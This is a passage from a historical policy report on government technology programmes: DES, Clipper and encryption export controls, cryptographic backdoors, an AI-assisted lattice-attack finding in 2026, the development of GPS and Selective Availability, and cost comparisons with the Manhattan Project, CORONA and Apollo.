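DES had a 56-bit key, down from 128 bits in IBM's earlier design. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 56 bits allow about 72 quadrillion. The NSA had wanted 48 bits, and IBM had been prepared to use 64, which would have made trying every key take 256 times as long as with 56. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine, which an intelligence agency could have afforded, could try every DES key in about a day.

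Critics also wrongly suspected a hidden weakness in the cipher's substitution tables, which the NSA had reviewed and whose design principles IBM kept secret. In 1990 two Israeli researchers published a powerful new attack and found that the tables resisted it remarkably well. IBM later said its designers had known about the attack by 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

The NSA allowed DES to be strong against mathematical attacks but kept its key short enough for a very rich attacker to find by brute force. This served both halves of the agency's mission for about two decades, because software and bank machines everywhere had to follow the standard. The advantage shrank as computers became cheaper. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days. DES also gave academics a serious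 modern cipher to study, which helped their field grow.

### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s ordinary telephones and computers could use encryption that the police could not easily break. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with a secret NSA cipher. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two federal bodies would each store half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves to decrypt calls.

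Civil-liberties groups and much of the computer industry objected. Few foreign buyers would want a phone whose keys the American government held, and criminals could use something else. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T's Bell Laboratories also found a technical flaw. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip to investigators, but only a 16-bit checksum protected the block. A user could try up to 65,536 values until a false block passed the checksum, then make an encrypted call that the stored keys could not open.

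The government also tried to create a market by ordering about 9,000 Clipper phones for the Justice Department. Unlike satellite pictures, the phones attracted hardly any other buyers, and the scheme had faded by 1996. Pessimists Archive claims that there was pressure in Britain too, where GCHQ was urging ministers before the 1997 election to outlaw public-key encryption unless the agency held the private keys.

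### Encryption as an export

The United States legally treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to export it. Officials usually allowed only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student found one such key in eight days using more than a hundred computers.

The export controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. Americans could legally use encryption of any strength at home, but companies selling worldwide preferred to make and support one version of their software, which had to be weak enough to export. The controls therefore slowed the spread of strong encryption for much of the 1990s, as the web became a mass market. They also did lasting harm. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still force some browsers and websites to use the old export-grade keys.

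Controls on companies did little to stop individuals. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which Americans could export freely. Supporters in Europe later scanned printed code and rebuilt a version of the program. Nobody could recall the copies, just as nobody can recall an AI model's weights once its developer has published them.

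Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had written, but officials told him he would need a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained its publication. The court then withdrew that decision so more judges could rehear the case.

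The judges never ruled, because in January 2000 the government let companies export most retail encryption of any strength after a one-time review, and let people post source code if they notified officials. Bernstein's case contributed to the change, as did pressure from the software industry, which was losing sales to foreign competitors and had allies in Congress. As in the case over *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article, the government backed down before the higher courts decided what it could suppress.

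### Hidden access

Covert influence over suppliers lasted longer than any of the public schemes. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. They had many of the machines built with weaknesses that the NSA and its German counterpart could exploit. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA kept its share until 2018. The customers had chosen a neutral supplier and could not easily inspect its designs. The Soviet Union and China, the most important targets, did not buy the machines.

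The NSA tried something similar with an open standard. Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers to make its keys, and in 2006 NIST approved several ways of generating them. One of these, Dual EC, came from the NSA and relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number that connected them. With that number and a short sample of the generator's output, an eavesdropper could predict everything it produced afterwards, including keys.

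Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007, though they could not show that anyone held the secret number. Many specialists avoided Dual EC because it was slow, but RSA Security made it the default in one of its products, reportedly under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. In 2013, press reports based on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had deliberately shaped the standard. NIST told people to stop using Dual EC and withdrew it in 2014.

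An episode at Juniper Networks suggests that someone other than its maker may gain control of a backdoor. Juniper had used Dual EC with its own point in some firewalls. In 2015 it found that an intruder had secretly replaced that point with another, which could have let the intruder decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls.

### A public contest for new standards

NIST already had a way of choosing ciphers that required less trust. From 1997 to 2000 it ran an open contest to replace DES, in which cryptographers from around the world attacked one another's proposals. A Belgian design won. In 2016 NIST began a similar contest for post-quantum cryptography, methods that run on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks by quantum ones.

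A quantum computer uses the physics of very small particles to perform some calculations in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large one could break both RSA, by factoring numbers quickly, and the Diffie-Hellman exchange. No such machine exists yet, but a spy can record encrypted messages today and keep them until one does.

NIST accepted 69 proposals for its first round. In 2022 researchers broke two that had survived for years, one with an ordinary laptop over a weekend. Those failures showed the value of the contest, because they came before anyone relied on the designs. In 2024 NIST published its main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding a short route between points is easy in two dimensions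 but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in hundreds.

The NSA now draws on this public process to protect its own secrets. In September 2022 the NSA (2022) announced which quantum-resistant algorithms networks carrying classified information would have to use. The Quantum Insider's *NSA Releases Future Quantum-Resistant (QR) Algorithm Requirements for National Security Systems* (2022) records that the agency based the list on NIST's selections. Its systems therefore depend partly on designs by academics, whose publications it had once tried to limit. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* honours Diffie for creating a new field of scientific inquiry.

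Open review can show only that nobody has reported solving a problem, not that the problem is hard. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen claimed to have found a fast quantum method for lattice problems. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, called it "an extremely big deal" if correct, but within about a week readers had found a bug and Chen withdrew the claim.

### An AI company finds a new attack

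In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a lattice-based candidate in a further NIST competition for digital signature schemes. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company said that the model did most of the research itself, while people set the direction, provided computing power and checked the results. The attack did not require changes to any product in use.

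On 16 November 2026 Anthropic sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, and on 30 November it published four papers produced with unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems on which the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards rely.

In a statement quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic says it tried and failed to turn the method into a practical threat to widely used systems. It still considers the two standards among the strongest available, but it has less long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns make encryption faster and may also help an attacker. The other three papers increased its confidence in lattices without that structure.

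The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The assessment explains that the improvement is asymptotic, meaning it concerns how fast the computation an attack requires grows as the problem gets larger.

An attack can be better in this sense but useless in practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old attack on a lattice of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ *n*)². At size 256, the old attack needs 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one needs 2¹²⁸⁰. At size 4,096, the old attack needs 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one needs only 2²⁸⁸⁰. The new attack is faster at the larger size, but nobody uses lattices that large, and 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps are still far too many to carry out.

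Anthropic's algorithm has a similar kind of growth. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep the size of each structured block at 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks, so their stronger versions do not have the larger blocks that would help the new attack most. CIRG calculated, with help from AI models, that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a Cornell cryptographer in the group, said this would need something "like a computer much larger than the observable universe" (Shao, 2026, *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough*).

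Reviewers took the result seriously because it uses ideas that were new to specialists. CIRG expects improvements soon but considers it an open question whether any will make real systems easier to break. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits cautioned that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they would run on do not exist.

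Anthropic handled the mathematics more carefully than the publicity. In the days before the release, rumours spread that an AI company had broken the encryption protecting the internet. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why people like him had been left to reassure the public that cryptocurrencies were safe. The company had given experts time to check its work, but while they kept the work confidential, nobody could use its details to correct the rumours.

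On 2 December the NSA announced that several unnamed AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. It called the threat significant and urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods at once. But a joint statement that day by the NSA and two other federal bodies said that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

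The new standards have just lost some of their theoretical support, but CIRG still advises moving to them quickly. Even with Anthropic's attack, they are much stronger against a quantum computer than the older systems. CIRG also recommends using the strongest available settings and combining methods based on different mathematics, so that one discovery does not expose everything. NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It told organisations to speed up their move, starting with the most critical systems, and said that advances in AI made it urgent to re-evaluate existing projections.

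GCHQ concealed its discovery of public-key methods for more than two decades, whereas Anthropic published two weeks after telling the government. Anthropic controlled the timing, and no law made its result secret from the moment it existed, as one might have for a bomb design. But the company gave up little by publishing an attack that nobody can carry out. A practical attack on a cipher in use would be a harder case, because a government would want to exploit it, its rivals would want to steal it and every user would need to know about it. The NSA has not said whether any of the other discoveries it mentioned comes close to being such an attack.

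## GPS: a military system that became a public service

The US military developed GPS to aim weapons and to replace many separate navigation systems, but anyone with a receiver can now use it free of charge. In cryptology, the government lost control because people could copy a cipher and run it themselves. But GPS receivers depend on satellites that the government owns and operates, so officials could still control the quality of the civilian signal, and for years they deliberately degraded it.

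### Finding a position from four signals

Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position from about 20,200 kilometres above the Earth. The signal takes roughly a fifteenth of a second to reach a receiver directly below. The receiver generates the same coded pattern as the satellite and shifts its copy until the two match. The size of the shift gives the signal's travel time, and multiplying that by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite.

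A GPS receiver needs its distances from four satellites to fix its position. Three would be enough if the receiver's clock were perfect. The satellites carry atomic clocks, but ordinary receivers use cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second puts every distance out by 300 metres. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND study for the White House, explains that the fourth satellite lets the receiver calculate its clock error and remove it.

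The correction works because the clock error adds the same amount to every measured distance. Suppose a car is on a straight road between two transmitters 600 kilometres apart, and its receiver measures 230 kilometres to one and 430 to the other. The total is 60 kilometres too long, so the clock error must have added 30 kilometres to each measurement. The car is really 200 kilometres from the first transmitter, and its clock is wrong by a ten-thousandth of a second. Two signals are enough here because there are two unknowns, the car's position on the road and the clock error. A GPS receiver has four unknowns (latitude, longitude, height and clock error), so it needs four signals.

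The receiver also ends up knowing the exact time, which phone networks, power grids and banks use to synchronise their equipment.

### Three programmes and a joint office

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that they could work out its orbit from the changing frequency of its radio signal. If they knew the orbit, they could reverse the calculation to locate the receiver. The laboratory used this method to build Transit, a satellite navigation system that helped the Navy's missile submarines find their position. The Navy opened Transit to civilians in 1967, and merchant ships and yacht owners began using it. But users sometimes had to wait hours for a satellite to pass, and the system didn't measure height and was too slow for aircraft.

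Two later programmes dealt with these weaknesses. The Naval Research Laboratory's Timation, begun in 1964, put very stable clocks into orbit. The Air Force's Project 621B aimed to provide continuous positions in three dimensions. Its noise-like coded signal resisted jamming and let all the satellites share a frequency. In tests in New Mexico that used transmitters on the ground and on balloons in place of satellites, it located aircraft to within about 16 metres. The Army had its own proposal, and a committee set up in 1968 spent several years discussing the design of a common system.

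In April 1973 the deputy secretary of defense, William Clements, put the Air Force in charge of a single satellite navigation programme. Colonel Bradford Parkinson ran its joint programme office, which included staff from the other services. His first proposal failed that August because it was largely the Air Force's Project 621B under a new name. The compromise kept the Air Force's signal but adapted its orbits from the Navy's Timation and used atomic clocks in space, which only the Navy had tested. The Pentagon approved the first phase in December. The Navstar Joint Program Office's *NAVSTAR Global Positioning System Program Management Plan* (1974) set common management and purchasing rules for all the services.

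### A programme the services would not pay for

At the National Reconnaissance Office, the CIA and the Air Force fought for control of satellites. GPS had the opposite problem, because every service would use it but none wanted to pay for a system that would help the others just as much. GPS was also harder to explain than a tank or an aircraft, because it supported other weapons and had no combat mission of its own. Parkinson's office therefore promoted it as a way to bomb more accurately.

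The first phase had a budget of about $100 million for four satellites, their rockets, receivers, a control station and testing. According to Pace and colleagues, that was apparently just enough for the satellites. In 1979 the Office of the Secretary of Defense cut $500 million, about 30 per cent, from the budget for 1981 to 1986, and the planned constellation shrank from 24 satellites to 18 plus three spares. Between 1980 and 1982 the programme lost all its funding in the budget process, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense restored it.

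In 1988 planners returned to 24 satellites, this time including the spares, because 18 had proved inadequate. The programme had planned to launch its main series of satellites only on the space shuttle, so the loss of *Challenger* had by then delayed them by two years. The military did not declare the basic civilian service ready until December 1993. Full military service followed in 1995, by which time GPS had cost more than $10 billion.

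Supporters of public research often cite GPS as something private investors would not have paid for. In *Funding the future*, Haddad (2026) reports that Jenn Gustetic of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, gives it as an example of government backing a technology with no obvious early market. That seems right, but the budget fights show that public funding was not secure. The armed services, which later depended on GPS, would not protect it in their budgets, and it survived because a few senior officials above them overruled the cuts.

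### What Reagan promised in 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet military facilities, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House said the United States was prepared to let civilian aircraft use GPS when it became operational in 1988. *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Soviet Attack* (Speakes, 1983) presented the offer as a way to help prevent another such tragedy.

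According to many accounts, President Reagan's announcement opened a purely military system to the public. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that he had ordered the system to be made available to everyone, and Pace and colleagues call his announcement the first American statement on civilian use.

Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, shows that the decision to give civilians access to GPS came before the 1983 statement. In a 1973 memorandum, Clements told the programme to consider civilian needs. Congress's auditors found in 1978 that GPS could greatly improve civil aviation, and in 1981 the Defense Department announced a policy of civilian access. Weeden found no directive that changed the programme after the 1983 statement, and the former officials he consulted could not remember one.

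The statement did turn a little-known plan into a public commitment, and officials who wanted better civilian service cited it in arguments within the government for years afterwards. Later promises were more specific. In 1991 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offered the world free civilian service for at least ten years from 1993. A year later the United States extended the offer for the foreseeable future and promised at least six years' notice before ending it. For an airline deciding whether to buy receivers, a notice period was more useful than a general offer of help.

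Surveyors had already started using GPS before the constellation was complete, because they could take measurements whenever enough satellites were overhead. The Commerce Department published draft standards for using GPS data in 1984. The industry's trade association estimated that satellite surveying cost a tenth to a fifth as much as traditional methods. Surveyors' purchases kept receiver companies in business while the loss of *Challenger* delayed satellite launches, and paid for research that made later receivers smaller and cheaper.

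### Selective Availability

None of these promises gave civilians the full accuracy of the system. The satellites transmitted a precise code for the military and a simpler one for civilians, and the military deliberately added a varying timing error, called Selective Availability, to the civilian signal. According to Lopez, writing for FlightGlobal, civilian users could expect accuracy of about 100 metres with the error and 10 metres or better without it. An error of 100 metres could put a ship on the wrong side of a harbour channel, though it matters little on the open ocean.

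Selective Availability, the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal, was useful only if American troops had military receivers and their enemies did not. In the crisis that led to the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon had too few military receivers. It hurriedly bought 10,000 civilian receivers from Trimble Navigation and 3,000 from Magellan Systems, and nearly 90 per cent of the receivers used in the war were commercial models. The error would have made these receivers less accurate, so the government switched it off, though any Iraqi soldier with a civilian receiver could also have benefited. The military later switched the error back on.

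Civilians were meanwhile learning to remove the error that the military added. In a method called differential GPS, a fixed station at a precisely surveyed position compares its true distance to each satellite with the distance its receiver measures. If the measured distance is 80 metres too long, the station broadcasts a correction of minus 80 metres. Nearby receivers can use the same correction because their signals contain almost the same error. The method requires no secret code or knowledge of how the military produced the error.

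The Coast Guard was building a network of these stations to give ships an accuracy of 10 metres or better around the American coast by 1996. The FAA planned to broadcast corrections from satellites to aircraft across the whole country. As Weeden points out, one federal agency was running a programme to undo another's. The Defense Department regarded the FAA's system as a threat to national security.

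Pace and colleagues doubted that Selective Availability did much to stop missiles. They calculated that GPS could improve the overall accuracy of missiles such as the Scud by 20 to 25 per cent, too little to change their effect appreciably, and that the degraded signal already provided most of that gain. They worried more about future cruise missiles. But they advised against switching Selective Availability off immediately, because the military still needed to show that it could deny accurate signals to an enemy in other ways, and because allies might have their own views. These were reasonable grounds for a delay, but weak grounds for keeping Selective Availability permanently when correction services were spreading.

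President Clinton's policy of March 1996 followed much the same reasoning. It committed the government to ending Selective Availability within ten years, giving the military time to develop ways of denying GPS to an enemy in a particular area. On 1 May 2000, on the defense secretary's recommendation, he ended it as of midnight, almost six years early. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) cited threat assessments that found the effect on national security would be minimal, and said the military had shown it could deny the signals region by region. Jamming can also block signals from foreign satellites, whereas limits on commercial imagery bind only American licence holders.

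Clinton's decision left the equipment in place, so a later president could have reversed it. In September 2007 the government announced that it would buy its next satellites, GPS III, without Selective Availability, which meant users would no longer have to rely only on a promise that it would stay off. The GPS.gov page *Selective Availability* says the 2007 decision made the 2000 one permanent, and that the United States has no intention of ever degrading the signal this way again.

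### Open specifications and no bill

A company does not need permission to make a GPS receiver. The government publishes an interface document that describes the civilian signals in enough detail for any engineer to design equipment that uses them, and a performance standard stating the accuracy and reliability users can expect. In September 1991, the Commerce Department let companies export ordinary civilian receivers without individual licences. Makers of encryption software had to wait until 2000 for comparable freedom. By the mid-1990s, civilian receivers outnumbered military ones by more than ten to one, and exports made up almost half of American manufacturers' sales.

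The state kept the satellites and ground stations, and private companies competed to sell the devices. This arrangement suited GPS because phones only receive the signal, so the satellites do no extra work when another million people switch theirs on. An AI service, by contrast, uses chips and electricity for every answer. To charge for GPS, the government would have had to encrypt the civilian signal or tax the equipment.

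Officials still considered charging civilians for GPS. Congress ordered a study of fees in 1984, and some people in the Defense Department revived the idea under President George W. Bush because they saw civilians as "free riders". Pace and colleagues had advised against direct charges because they thought fees would give other countries a reason to build a competing system, and that foreign governments which paid for GPS would expect a say in running it. Bush's December 2004 policy confirmed that the service would remain free.

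Taxpayers continued to fund GPS, mostly through the defence budget, which caused a long argument about priorities. The military didn't want to finance features that only civilians needed, and the Department of Transportation had far less money. The 1996 policy created a board that the two departments chaired together, but civilian agencies complained that the Defense Department still controlled the budget and moved slowly on decisions it disliked. In 2004 Bush replaced the board with a more senior committee and provided for civilian funding of some additions, but Weeden finds that the tension persisted. Civilian agencies still had much less say than the military in the future of GPS long after the public could use it on equal terms.

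### What the public gained

The best-known estimate of the benefits comes from *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), which the research institute RTI International produced for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report puts the gains from private-sector use in the United States between 1984 and 2017 at about $1.4 trillion, in 2017 dollars.

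| Sector | Benefit, billions of 2017 dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 686 | 51% |
| Vehicle fleets and logistics | 325 | 24% |
| Phone and other location services | 216 | 16% |
| Surveying | 48 | 4% |
| Oil and gas | 46 | 3% |
| Electricity | 16 | 1% |
| Mining | 12 | 1% |
| Agriculture | 6 | less than 1% |
| Maritime | negligible | – |
| **Total** | **1,355** | |

The researchers combined interviews with nearly 200 specialists, surveys of surveyors and smartphone users, economic models and national statistics. They counted higher productivity, better products, personal enjoyment, and the health and environmental benefits of burning less fuel. For each sector, they compared actual outcomes with a hypothetical scenario in which civilians had no GPS but kept the older navigation and timing systems. If an older system could have done a job well enough, they gave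 GPS no credit for it. The maritime figure is negligible because ships already had adequate alternatives.

This method is much better than counting every sale that involves a GPS receiver, but the result depends on how well the alternatives would have worked. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backup navigation systems, complained that the study's conclusions seemed contradictory. The study called GPS transformative and an outage damaging, yet assumed that other technologies, such as the radio navigation system Loran, would have provided much of the same benefit without GPS. Both findings can be true because the government switched off Loran's signal in favour of GPS, so ships that gained little from the change could still suffer badly if GPS failed. The study estimates that an outage would cause losses of about $1 billion a day if foreign satellite systems failed too.

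A larger uncertainty is in telecommunications, which accounts for half the total. Much of that benefit would disappear if, without GPS, phone companies would have found another way to synchronise their networks. O'Connor and colleagues give a range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion and advise treating the main figure as a rough order of magnitude.

The estimated $1.4 trillion in benefits was a return on private investment as well as on the roughly $10 billion that the government had spent by 1995. About 90 per cent of the benefits came after 2010, nearly four decades after the joint office opened, and depended on smartphones and wireless networks that private companies had spent heavily to build. The estimate also excludes military uses and benefits outside the United States. It supports the claim that an open public signal can be very valuable, but gives little help in predicting which other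 public technologies will be, or when.

### Why other countries built their own

Other powers have their own satellite navigation systems even though GPS is free and open. Russia already had GLONASS, inherited from the Soviet Union. In 1995 Pace and colleagues thought a true competitor unlikely as long as the United States ran GPS reliably and did not charge for it. The United States met both conditions, but the European Union started Galileo in 1999. Washington had blocked earlier European attempts to take part in GPS or create an international system. Europe mainly wanted a system under its own control and work for its own space industry, and a better or cheaper American signal could provide neither.

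According to Weeden, some American officials had also hoped that worldwide use of GPS would let the United States control access to satellite navigation. Their attempts to talk the Europeans out of Galileo strengthened support for it. The most serious dispute was over a protected Galileo signal that would have overlapped with a new American military signal, so that the United States could not have jammed the first without jamming the second. In December 2001 the deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers asking for help, but the ministers had no say over the programme. The two sides settled the dispute in 2004, when Europe agreed to move its signal so that the two no longer directly overlapped, and both sides promised civilian signals that would work together and remain free.

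The United States later held similar technical talks with other countries, including China, which had developed its own system, BeiDou. Many phones now use several systems at once, which lets them find a position faster and keep working if one constellation has a fault. But the civilian signals are close together in frequency, which makes it easier to jam all of them without affecting military signals. An attacker can also "spoof" a receiver by sending it false signals. In 2024 an organisation of flight operators found that spoofing was affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia. That July, a federal advisory board warned that Galileo and BeiDou were offering more advanced services and better protection than GPS.

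### The ground system that never took over

The United States has also struggled to modernise its own system. Raytheon, now part of RTX, was contracted to build the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX), which was supposed to replace both the software that commands the GPS satellites and a separate system for handling launches and faults. OCX was years late, which held up civilian improvements such as L5, a signal designed for aviation and other safety-critical uses.

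In July 2025 the U.S. Space Force, which now runs GPS, accepted a modernised ground control system called OCX and said it was closer to regular use. Tests with the rest of GPS then revealed widespread failures that the government and Raytheon could not fix soon enough to be useful, according to Inside GNSS's *Space Force Terminates GPS Next Generation Ground Control Program*. The Pentagon cancelled OCX on 17 April 2026. DefenseScoop's *Space Force cancels contract with RTX for next-gen ground segment* (2026) puts its cost at about $6.27 billion by that January, more than half of what all of GPS had cost by 1995, not adjusted for inflation.

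The public service continued because the Space Force had kept the old control system, which Lockheed Martin manages, and had improved it in stages over the previous decade. Those upgrades had already done part of the work intended for OCX by making the newer satellites' encrypted military signal usable. In a statement carried by GPS World, an official concluded that the military should buy improvements in small steps and avoid complex "all or nothing" systems.

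That month the Space Force gave Lockheed another $105 million to prepare the old system for launching and checking GPS III satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract* reported that the longer-term plan remained unclear and that RTX still had a contract for the next version of OCX.

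## What the four programmes had in common, and how typical they were

In all four programmes the government wanted something for its own use, and companies or universities built most of it. The programmes differed widely in secrecy, cost and whether anyone expected them to end.

| | Nuclear weapons | Satellite reconnaissance | Cryptology | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsor** | Army; civilian commission from 1947 | CIA and Air Force | Defense Department | Defense Department |
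| **Directing body** | Manhattan Engineer District | Bissell and Ritland's joint office; NRO from 1961 | NSA | Joint programme office under the Air Force |
| **Main contractors** | DuPont, Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman, University of California | Lockheed, Itek, Kodak, General Electric, Douglas | IBM, RCA, Sperry Rand and others | Rockwell, later Lockheed Martin and Raytheon |
| **Cost** | $1.9 billion to the end of 1945 | About $850 million for CORONA | No comparable total | About $10 billion to 2002 |
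| **Who in Congress knew** | A handful of leaders during the war; a joint committee of 18 from 1946 | Perhaps three to five senior members at first | A few senior members until Senate hearings in 1975 | Any member who asked |
| **What was secret** | The whole project until August 1945; weapon designs still | CORONA's purpose until 1995; the NRO's name until 1992 | Methods and targets, still | Mainly the keys to the military signal |
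| **First civilian use** | Private power reactors, allowed from 1954 | Landsat survey satellite, 1972; sharp commercial pictures, 1999 | Private codes are older than the NSA; a public standard came in 1977 | Surveying, early 1980s |
| **Who challenged state control** | Project scientists, power companies, *The Progressive* | Foreign sellers, then American firms | Academics, programmers, software companies | Civilian agencies, correction services, Europe |

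### How far the shared features go

Of the features that admirers of these programmes usually credit for their success, only the use of private contractors fits all four without qualification. The others are a government customer with one clear need, a small directing office, protected funding and patience with early failure.

The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb and CORONA had to photograph the Soviet Union, but GPS had to satisfy several customers at once. Its programme office described a design that combined the best features of earlier satellite concepts and also covered the Army's requirements (Navstar JPO, 1974). The NSA's customers always need to know what foreign governments are saying.

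Small offices directed CORONA and GPS, and Groves ran a huge workforce through a fairly small staff. The NSA, by contrast, was a large organisation, and its codebreakers could judge a contractor's work because they were going to use it.

Funding was most secure for the programmes that the fewest people knew about. The War Department hid the bomb's funding in its appropriations, and the CIA started CORONA with money from a reserve fund. Robert McDonald writes in *CORONA: Success for Space Reconnaissance* (1995) that perhaps as few as three to five senior members of Congress took part in approving the programme. The Pentagon had to justify GPS in public. In 1978 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, estimated that GPS would cost $3.7 billion. Two years later, GAO's *NAVSTAR Should Improve the Effectiveness of Military Missions* put the cost of acquiring and maintaining the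 system through 2000 at $8.6 billion, a broader estimate that included launches on the space shuttle. The auditors also warned that GPS would cost far more than the Pentagon could save by using its other navigation systems less, so the case for it depended on better accuracy and coverage.

GAO's *Issues Concerning the Department of Defense's Global Positioning System* (1983) then found that the Pentagon had overstated the savings from buying satellites under a multi-year contract and had not based its estimate for the spacecraft on firm offers from contractors. No auditor published anything similar about Oak Ridge or CORONA while contractors were building them. Such audits gave opponents of GPS material to use against the programme, but Congress also learned from them what it was buying.

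The lesson about patience with failure comes mostly from CORONA. The bomb's managers hedged against failure by funding several methods at once. The GPS programme tested its signals in the desert before launching any satellites, and its supporters had to tolerate delays and rising costs more than repeated failures.

The usual list describes a crash programme with a definite product, so it fits the Manhattan Project and CORONA well, GPS partly and the NSA badly. Stine adds a perceived threat, which helped to persuade politicians to pay for the bomb and the Apollo moon programme. Fear of a rival was also behind CORONA and the NSA, but it had less to do with GPS, which even the armed services hesitated to fund.

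### Secrecy, permanence and law

The government kept CORONA's purpose secret for thirty-seven years, whereas GPS was public from the start. This difference affected democratic debate as well as budgets. During the 1960 presidential campaign, supporters of John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over the supposed "missile gap". McDonald recounts that Kennedy's opponent, Vice-President Richard Nixon, knew about CORONA's first pictures but apparently felt unable to use them. One successful flight could hardly have settled whether the gap existed, but voters didn't know the government had this evidence.

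A wartime project like the Manhattan Project, which delivered in three years, has to stay ahead only until it finishes. The NSA is permanent, so it has to stay ahead of every university and company that enters its field for as long as it exists. Its lead lasted a long time by ordinary standards, but academics still closed much of the gap.

The government had a legal monopoly only on nuclear technology. This was practical to enforce because a company can't enrich uranium without a large, conspicuous factory. The government had no comparable law against inventing ciphers or selling satellite pictures, and it let anyone build a GPS receiver.

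### What the programmes cost

The Manhattan Project's share of United States gross domestic product (GDP) depends on the period measured, so a quoted share means little unless the writer states the period. The project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, which was about 0.3 per cent of the roughly $656 billion in GDP for 1943, 1944 and 1945 combined. Stine puts the share in the most expensive year at 0.4 per cent. A full year of spending at the rate of August 1944, the most expensive month, would have taken 0.6 per cent. The project's total cost equalled about 0.8 per cent of GDP in 1944 alone.

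People often cite Apollo alongside the bomb, though it was not one of the four programmes. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives a total of $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973. Stine's figure is $19.4 billion. Most of the difference is $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead, which only the higher figure includes.

CORONA's official costs are still partly secret. John McMahon, a former deputy director of the CIA, put the total at $850 million. Bissell's 1958 outline allowed only about $24 million for twelve rockets and upper stages, or $2 million per vehicle, which a later memorandum released by the NRO calls "a rather arbitrary allowance". In fiscal year 1959 alone, the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency ARPA spent $132 million on Discoverer, CORONA's cover programme, though that sum probably covered more than rockets.

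The cost usually given for GPS is $10 billion. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System: A Shared National Asset* (1995) explains that this figure covers every part of the system through fiscal year 2002. It therefore included several years of planned spending, and the government had spent less than that when full military service began in 1995.

| Programme | Cost in dollars of the time | Average share of GDP per year | Share in peak year | Total cost as share of one year's GDP |
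|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1943–45 | $1.9 billion | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% (1944) |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $25.8 billion | 0.2% | 0.4% | 3.2% (1966) |
| CORONA, 1958–72 | $0.85 billion | 0.007% | about 0.03% | 0.1% (1965) |
| GPS, 1974–2002 | about $10 billion | about 0.005% | not known | 0.1% (1995) |

The two peak shares of 0.4 per cent are Stine's, and the peak share for CORONA uses the Discoverer spending of 1959. The other shares come from dividing each cost by GDP. The figures for CORONA and GPS are rough.

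In an average year the Manhattan Project took a larger share of GDP than Apollo, though their peak shares were equal. But Apollo lasted so much longer that its total cost, as a share of a single year's GDP, was almost four times as large. The annual share is the better guide to how much a programme strained the supply of workers, materials and money at the time, and the total share is the better guide to how much the country gave up for it.

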